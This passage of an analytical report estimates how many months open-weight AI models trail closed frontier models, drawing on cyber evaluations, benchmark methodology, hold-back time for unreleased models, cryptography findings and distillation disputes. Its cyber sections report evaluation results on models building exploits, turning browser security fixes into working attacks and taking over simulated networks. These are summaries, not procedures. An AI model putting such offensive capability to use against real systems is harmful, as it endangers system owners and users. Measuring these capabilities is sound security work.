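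GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI found similar performance at all four difficulty levels, though the expert level had only 8 tasks, so the comparison there is weak evidence. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

In the second kind of test, the model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help. AISI's main example is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber skills even at release.

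AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Still, the networks are closer than the narrow tasks to what an attacker does, even though they lack the active defenders that a well-guarded company would have. If open-weight models are weakest at long, connected work, the narrow tasks will understate their lag for a state that wants to use them for such work.

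AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 gave a lag of six to ten months. The lag on these tests has therefore narrowed, but AISI does not expect this result to predict the next one. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 caught up only with models released before those jumps.

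CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were like those of Opus 4.6. Because CAISI used different tasks from AISI's narrow tests, the agreement between their results is fairly good evidence for a lag of about four months. But the April models were well ahead of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. The gap was much smaller in school mathematics, where the same four models all scored between 95% and 98% on one of CAISI's tests.

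A third estimate, by Lyptus Research, falls between AISI's two results. In its study of 291 tasks, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of hacking tasks that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models could handle tasks about half as long as the closed models could.

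Lyptus also found that results depend heavily on how much text a model can process. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and tasks of 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. On the study's trend, that improvement equals about ten months of progress, well over the lag between open and closed models. A comparison that gives the two sides different token limits could therefore greatly overstate or understate the lag.

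### GLM-5.3 and the claims about it

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the first real test of whether open-weight developers could follow the April jump. In August 2026, Z.ai claimed that it had. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. This beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest closed models at the time. GLM-5.3 scored lower than both on ExploitBench.

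GLM-5.3 shows no lag behind the closed frontier on CyberGym. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) places it six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI, where it ranks first among open-weight models.

The two results are compatible, since a model can lead on one benchmark and trail on an index of several. Z.ai also chose which scores to announce. Safeguards may have affected the results too. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it compared it with versions of the American models whose outer safeguards the companies had switched off, because a refusal would otherwise have counted as a failure. Z.ai presumably had to test the versions ordinary customers get. Barry's figure is probably the better guide to how GLM-5.3 compares overall.

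Anthropic's researchers nonetheless took the model seriously. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that it can build complete exploits without human help, which they say Mythos Preview was the first model to do, five months earlier. They also report that CAISI, in a newer assessment, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in portraying open ones as dangerous, although that interest would hardly lead it to exaggerate how quickly a competitor was catching up. The ability to build complete exploits does not show that GLM-5.3 builds them as well as Mythos Preview does.

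Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The experiment doesn't measure the lag behind closed models, but it suggests that a state relying on open weights would have had a serious hacking tool by autumn 2026, for use on its own systems or on someone else's.

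### Visual assembly

Epoch AI has also measured the lag with a benchmark that tests whether a model can reason about assembling IKEA furniture from 60 photographs of three builds. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones.

The best score on this benchmark had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. At a steady pace, that is about 36 percentage points in seven months. The benchmark is small and three pieces of furniture are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with open-weight developers having put more effort into text and code than into images. A state that wanted a model to guide repairs or inspect equipment might be further behind than the general indexes suggest.

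### Is the lag shrinking?

The table lists the main figures by the period or model release they describe. Figures in days are Raschka's calculations, at about 30 days to the month.

| Date | Measure | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To November 2024 | Separate benchmarks | Best available | 5–22 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2024 | Progress Index | Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | Raschka |
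| January 2025 | Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| January 2023–October 2025 | ECI | Best available | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| January–September 2025 | AISI's cyber tests | Leading releases | 6–10 months | AISI |
| January–May 2026 | ECI | Best available | 4 months (6 on point estimates) | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | Open models | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | SemiAnalysis's tests | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
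| June 2026 | 15 general benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| June 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| September 2026 | Task length (METR data) | Open-weight trend | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
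| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

No trend holds across all these measures. The lag on general capability has been roughly level since early 2025. AISI's estimates of the lag on cyber skills fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's estimate for a newer model is near the top of AISI's range. AISI and Barry use different tests, so the apparent increase may not be real.

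Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim for a shrinking lag. They find that the time open models take to match the first closed model of an era has halved with each era, most recently to 4.8 months, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. But three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 came out within three weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests, and open models took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the time would have fallen from 8.5 months to 6 instead of 4.8.

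Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, showed in *Prediction* (June 2026) how easily a trend in the lag can mislead. He fitted a line to the lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. He then did the same for 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag was almost perfectly flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately.

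3 December was also the date of Raschka's comparison, which still put Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind on the Progress Index, a different index from the one Dborin extrapolated. The lag showed no sign of vanishing, and Dborin had not expected it to. His results suggest that much of the apparent catching up comes from progress in coding, so a government that needs a model mainly for software has more reason for optimism than one that needs it for other work.

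The closed frontier has advanced more than twice as fast since September 2024 as models without reasoning training did, so open-weight developers have had to speed up by a similar amount to stay four to six months behind. But nearly all these figures come from public benchmarks, and the LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* estimates that such benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

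## What the published figures leave out

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of a four-month average lag may be too low. One is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. The other is that its index covers only models with enough public results to score, and leading closed developers sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves. An excluded state could therefore misjudge both models, since the one it downloads may be weaker than its scores suggest and the best closed one may be a model that no outsider can test.

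### Private and public benchmarks

The LessWrong analysis that estimated the lag is understated by almost a factor of two used 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, with about 110 data points. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measure the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open-weight model does. For example, o1-preview was the first closed model to cross some thresholds, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to reach them. Each benchmark where this happened adds a lag of 4.3 months, which the analysts assign to January 2025, when R1 caught up.

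An open-weight model that crosses several thresholds at once can add long lags to the data as well as short ones. Suppose three closed models reach 30%, 35% and 40% on a test in January, April and August. In October an open-weight model scores 41%, the first to reach even 30%. Its lag on release day is two months, but it adds lags of nine, six and two months to the data. In this way, Kimi K2.5 added a lag of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, although the analysts agree that the model was closer to the frontier than that.

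The 8 to 10 months therefore include time spent waiting for a better open-weight model, as Epoch AI's averages do, and aren't comparable to a lag on release day. The analysts' result for public benchmarks matches Epoch AI's four months under the 5% rule and six on point estimates, so their method probably doesn't explain why the private lag looks so long.

On both sets of benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real.

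Several of the data's weaknesses make the private lag look too long. Few benchmarks have results for every important model. The analysts dropped a data point when a missing model would probably have changed the lag substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the analysts overruled it only to keep data points it had rejected. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little above its true level. Benchmark owners usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck.

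OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, a private benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and closed developers may have seen private ARC-AGI questions when the benchmark's owners tested models through the developers' own services. Such access would raise closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag.

### Why the private lag is longer

Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. A developer can do this without cheating outright, for example by failing to remove published test questions from a model's training data, training it on very similar tasks, or keeping whichever version scores best.

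Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American laboratories do, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this focus. He considers their models strong, though less robust in use. For example, they perform less well on long inputs, and he has to restart them more often during long tasks.

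A second explanation is faulty hosting. Owners of private benchmarks do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, where the developer could keep them, so they may use another company that runs the published weights and promises not to store anything. The LessWrong analysts, METR and Epoch AI all take this precaution. But a hosting company can set up a model incorrectly, which makes the model's answers slightly worse. This is hard to notice without running the same test through several hosts.

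The lag is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, and hosting faults would have to be large and common to explain all of that difference. Four months of frontier progress is nearly 5 points on the ECI, more than the 3.4-point gain from Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6. Bad hosting would therefore have to lower a typical open-weight model's performance by more than that upgrade's gain, on most of the private benchmarks, without the testers noticing. A smaller effect is plausible, and a state with competent engineers could avoid it by running the weights properly itself.

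The third explanation is that the private benchmarks test different skills. The public ones mostly cover science and general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, and programming. The private ones include research-level mathematics, abstract puzzles, unusual machine-learning problems, long tasks and questions about long stories. If open-weight models are worse at unfamiliar or lengthy work, they will lag further on the private set even if nobody has tuned models to the public one. The analysts found a longer lag on reasoning benchmarks than in other categories, but all three of those benchmarks were private, so the data cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of testing different skills.

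Comparing a public and a private test of the same skill would help, and the results for GLM-5.2 come close to that because both tests involve software. It matched a closed model two months older on a public test of command-line work, but did significantly worse than one four months older on CAISI's unpublished software test. CAISI ran the weights itself, so careless hosting cannot explain the weaker result. This favours tuning as an explanation, though it is only one model and the two tests surely differ in other ways.

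Developers' tuning for public tests and differences in the skills tested probably both contribute. If tuning is a cause, a state should distrust public scores in general. If the private tests measure other skills, public scores may be a fair guide to the work the public tests cover, and the state only has to find out whether it needs models for other work.

### One number for many skills

Lambert raises a related objection to indexes, that describing the gap as a single distance hides which skills open-weight models have matched. Suppose an index averages ten tests. One open-weight model is 4 points behind the best closed model on every test. Another matches it on eight tests and is 20 points behind on the other two. Both are 4 points behind on the index, but the second would be a poor choice for a state whose work resembles those two tests.

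The tests also change. Lambert estimates that the industry shifts its focus to new kinds of tasks every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT's release it focused on conversation, simple code and mathematics, then on harder programming and agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Developers of closed models are now starting on specialised work in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare.

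He expects open-weight developers to struggle more with this specialised work, because its training data are less public than computer code. He admits there is little evidence yet, since such work is hard to test. But if he is right, an index made up mostly of programming and mathematics could show a steady lag of a few months while the lag grew in legal or medical work, the kind governments do a great deal of.

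High benchmark scores can also overstate how useful closed models are. Lambert points out that Google's Gemini 3 did extremely well on benchmarks but mattered little where people were using agents. An open-weight model that matches such a score may not have matched anything users valued.

### Hold-back time

None of these corrections covers models that a developer has not released. The hold-back time is the time between a developer having a capability and releasing a model that has it. Adding it to the usual figure gives the total lag:

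total lag = released lag + hold-back time

The released lag starts on the day a closed model with a given capability was generally released. The total lag starts earlier, on the day some developer first had that capability in-house. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days, for instance, run from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If Anthropic first had a model that good on 1 July, the hold-back time would be 62 days and the total lag 155 days, or about five months.

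The sum includes the time a company held back the capability that the open-weight model has matched. A model that a company is hiding today does not yet affect the sum, but it immediately widens the capability gap.

The lag should be counted from the date when the first closed developer had the capability, but outsiders rarely know that date. They learn that a model exists from a leak, an evaluation or a published result, usually some time after the developer first had it. An estimate of the lag based on such dates is therefore a minimum.

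Open-weight developers also have finished models that they have not yet published. The lag figures do not need correcting for these models, because a state cannot use the weights until it can download them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an example of this sum, though some of the dates are uncertain. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Leaked ‘Claude Mythos,’ Begins Early Trials*, the model became known through a draft blog post Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable store of files. Anthropic then said it had finished training the model and begun early trials, and that the model was better than Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. In April, AISI recorded the model's jump in cyber skills.

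Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The article gives June as the launch date, but that is probably the date for the later Mythos 5, since AISI had already tested Mythos Preview in April.

How long the public waited for a model equal to Mythos Preview depends on the test. GPT-5.5, the other model behind AISI's April jump, went on sale on 23 April. If it was about as good as Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, the wait was only weeks. But on ExploitBench, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fell well short of Mythos Preview.

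The next candidate is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in early June. If it was as capable as Mythos Preview, the hold-back time was at least two months, counting from AISI's results, and perhaps as much as four if Anthropic finished training in February.

Fable 5 came with safeguards, so paying customers could not necessarily use all of its hacking skills. The hold-back time can therefore differ between skills in the same model. A company may sell a model to everyone for office work but restrict its ability to attack networks to approved customers, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber.

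The closest open-weight match for Mythos Preview is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which by Anthropic's account could build complete exploits five months after Mythos Preview first did. If Fable 5 was the first model on general release with that ability, about two of those months passed before its release and three after it. A state that looked only at models on sale would therefore have measured a lag of three months instead of five.

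That match is on only one ability, however. Barry's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a range of cyber tests, which leaves open whether it has caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview overall. Counting back from October gives March or April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared, but if the count should start from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, it gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was known. No published result shows that an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview overall.

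Anthropic was meanwhile using Mythos Preview for research. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected a system in use.

HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, but its designers withdrew it from the standards process about 17 hours after the attack became public. According to Qtonic Quantum's company newsletter, Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June. For at least four weeks, then, Anthropic and the people it chose to tell knew that a candidate for a security standard was weak, while a government planning to use HAWK would have continued with its plans.

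### The cryptography papers of 30 November

Anthropic published four more papers on 30 November 2026, this time on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about such grids seem very hard even for a quantum computer. Two American security standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on that difficulty. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key for encrypted messages, and ML-DSA creates and checks digital signatures.

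The main paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind both standards. The method is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, according to an Anthropic statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). This means it is faster once the keys are large enough, and they would have to be much larger than any in use.

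An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(n/2 + 500). The two are equal at n = 1,000. The new attack is faster for larger keys, taking 2^1500 steps instead of 2^2000 at n = 2,000. It is slower for smaller keys, taking 2^600 steps instead of 2^200 at n = 200.

At the key sizes people use, the new method is much slower than known attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal reports that the number of quantum operations required would be at least 302 digits long. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) puts the requirement at "21000" quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and adds that the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The comparison with atoms makes sense only if the figure is 2^1000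 and the formatting lost the exponent. That number has 302 digits, so the two reports probably draw on the same calculation.

The papers do not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and they don't affect RSA, an older method that much of the internet still uses, or the elliptic-curve signatures that protect Bitcoin. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* adds that Anthropic found no better attack on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers.

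The findings weaken confidence in one branch of the mathematics. Both standards use structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes them more efficient. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in these, and more in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. Twenty-one independent cryptographers reviewed the work before publication. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, they concluded that larger keys would add less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. They expect someone to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether improvements could ever threaten keys of normal size.

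Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the reviewers and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advise organisations to adopt the new standards. Stopping now would leave those organisations with older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break.

The results matter for the lag because Anthropic says it found them with unreleased Claude models. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography researcher who saw the work early, said on X that it seemed to come entirely from prompting Claude, according to WSOC-TV. Anthropic sent drafts to several cryptographers on 16 November and also gave them to the US government. The models could therefore produce these results by mid-November at the latest, two weeks before the public learned of them.

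The papers do not show how far this model is ahead of those on sale. To find out, someone would have to give Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro the same problems, with as much computing time and expert guidance as Anthropic used. Those models might fail completely or find something similar. The two weeks did no harm in this case because the attack was impractical. Had it been practical, anyone with the draft could have spent those weeks replacing their own encryption or reading other people's messages.

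### The NSA's warning

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, issued a warning that seems more serious. The agency said leading AI companies had made discoveries that posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and it told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move to newer encryption faster. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* cites an American official as saying the warning was about a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published that week.

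The NSA and two other government offices then issued a calmer joint statement. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies said American developers had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use, but they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also urged everyone to upgrade quickly. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company "were briefed on something". He called it a big deal but said he could not yet give all the details.

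It is unclear from press accounts whether the companies made these discoveries with released or unreleased models, so the warning does not prove that companies hold models back for long. It does show that a result can be kept secret even if the model behind it has been released. The American government and some American companies knew what the weakness was, while other governments could read only that it existed. A foreign state with a good open-weight model could try to find the weakness itself, but it would not know where to look.

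### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI provided another example in October 2026, when it published mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so a manuscript is better evidence than a company's own benchmark score. But the published proofs are a selection, and they do not show how many problems the model failed to solve or how much computing time it needed. Nobody outside OpenAI could test the model on a new problem.

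If the model was still unreleased on 3 December, OpenAI had held it back for about two months after publishing the manuscripts, plus the time it took to produce them. No outsider can calculate the total lag yet, because no open-weight developer is known to have matched the model.

### An estimate of the total lag

The following is a rough estimate for early December 2026, in months:

| | Low | Middle | High |
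|---|---|---|---|
| Released lag | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Hold-back time | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total lag | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The low figure for the released lag is Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days on the Progress Index. The middle figure is Epoch AI's average on point estimates, and the high figure is the top of the range for private benchmarks. The middle and high figures come from earlier in 2026, so using them for December assumes the lag has not changed much since.

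The hold-back times are less certain. The one-month figure is roughly how long a company might need to test a finished model before selling it. The two-month and four-month figures come from a shorter and a longer reading of the Mythos Preview case, and a single model is weak evidence for either.

The total lag is therefore probably between 4 and 14 months, with 8 months as the best guess. It could be closer to 4 months for programming, where open-weight models do best, and closer to 14 for unfamiliar problems or for hacking skills that companies keep from ordinary customers. These estimates apply only if companies eventually sell what they build, which a single AGI project might never do.

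## How open-weight developers catch up, and why they publish weights

The best open-weight models lag closed frontier models by only a few months, despite their developers having much less computing power than their competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, counting all uses, including experiments and serving customers.

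Followers can save compute in several ways. Epoch AI judges each by whether it helps the follower more than the leader, since otherwise it doesn't help the follower catch up. If everyone learns to train models with half the compute, the leader still has ten times as much compute as the follower.

### Falling compute needs

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two causes: chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. They write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as

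p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

The improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets developers build a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). Leaders benefit from the performance effect too, so by the time a smaller developer can afford to match last year's best model, the leader has usually built a better one. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual reaching the same capability in turn, with both companies well past it by the time the individual gets there.

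So the access effect explains why followers arrive at all. Whether it explains why they arrive within months depends on how fast compute needs fall. If a follower's budget stays fixed, the wait is roughly

wait in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly gain)

The compute ratio is the compute the leader used divided by the compute available to the follower. The yearly gain is the factor by which the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls each year. The first four rows below use figures that Pilz and colleagues collected, converted to yearly rates.

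| What developers trained | Period | Yearly gain | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early image classifier (operations) | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
| Image classifiers (operations) | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| GPT-3 equivalent (price) | 2020–2022 | 3.2-fold | 2 years |
| Image classifier, 93% accuracy (price) | 2017–2021 | 3.8-fold | 1.7 years |
| Recent language models (highest estimates) | Recent years | 60-fold | 7 months |

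The rates in the two price rows include the effect of cheaper chips. The GPT-3 figure also relies on a claim by Mosaic, which sold training services, that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost.

At the older rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be years behind. Only the highest estimate gives a wait close to the measured lag, and that estimate may be too high. Newer models often use more compute to answer a question, so comparing only training compute makes them look more efficient than they are. Some developers may also have saved compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, and in an estimate based on their models, that saving would look like better algorithms.

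Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its figure for GPT-5, released 260 days earlier, is nearly seven times as high, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, but is speculative. The two models are probably about equally capable. If so, DeepSeek needed about a seventh of the compute to match GPT-5. A threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would cut the requirement by a factor of only 2.2 in 260 days, so another factor of about three must come from elsewhere, unless the GPT-5 figure is too high.

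Followers can close the gap completely on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them almost not at all since then. But leaders can also widen the gap by spending more on training. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

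### Published research and reported results

A follower can also avoid paying for failed experiments. Before OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, a company with a small budget had to weigh reasoning models against many other ideas that might lead nowhere. Afterwards, it knew that reasoning models worked and could put most of its researchers on them. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it.

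OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1, yet DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the first o1 model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that the full o1 took ten times as many. It has also heard, but only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, DeepSeek may have had the idea early and spent much of the four months on engineering, training and testing.

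In an older case, from biology, a small academic team built a close imitation of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its appearance. The team knew the broad design but none of the detail, yet knowing that the approach worked was enough for it to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Its version, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half the compute.

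Epoch AI doubts that copying of this kind makes up for a tenfold handicap. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months of training to use it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy what works.

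Z.ai's latest models suggest that three months can be too pessimistic. According to the company's description of *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the further training that follows the first and largest run. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after it published GLM-5.2. By Z.ai's own figures, the new model more than doubled the old one's scores on tests of exploiting security flaws. A developer that already has a good base model may therefore be able to follow the leader in some skills without training a new one.

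In his newsletter, Interconnects AI, Lambert expects open models to stay close behind closed ones in coding, partly because so much code is public. A computer can also check automatically whether a program works, so developers trying to catch up can easily grade their models' attempts.

The leaders also benefit from the followers' research. DeepSeek has published several methods for saving compute, which American companies with ten times the hardware can also use. Cloutier and colleagues expect other laboratories to reverse-engineer every advance sooner or later. They are probably right, but the leaders would then reverse-engineer the followers' advances too.

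### What closed developers allege about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In the strict sense, the new model learns to match the probabilities that the older one gives to every possible output. Customers of a closed service mostly see only the finished text, so outsiders have to train on the text instead. The technique is common and usually uncontroversial, as when companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

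Distillation is controversial when a company does it to a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that a follower can start learning from a closed model within a day of its release.

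American officials later made the same accusation. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

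China's commerce ministry called the American charges groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory.

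The ministry both denies the distillation and justifies it. If everyone distils, it is less shameful for Chinese companies to do so, but that isn't evidence that they didn't. Anthropic, meanwhile, competes with these companies and supports limits on chip sales to China. It argues that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, which would also explain why the chip limits seem to have had so little effect. Outsiders cannot check the account records behind its claims.

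In July, Americans alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation. Researchers with no obvious stake objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). It is quite possible that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale and that Kimi K3 is still mostly its own work.

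### How much distillation contributes

Epoch AI thinks distillation best explains how developers with little compute keep up. It estimates, with low confidence, that distillation makes training several times more efficient. Unlike cheaper chips or published algorithms, distillation helps followers much more than leaders, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from.

Distillation requires little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. If each exchange with Claude contains 10,000 tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would total at least 100 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model's later training. DeepSeek's would total only 1.5 billion. Claude's outputs therefore probably explain little of DeepSeek's progress, unless DeepSeek had other sources of them or chose its questions very well.

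The results of DeepSeek's own experiment also depended heavily on the test and the size of the new model. The smaller models started as versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
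| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

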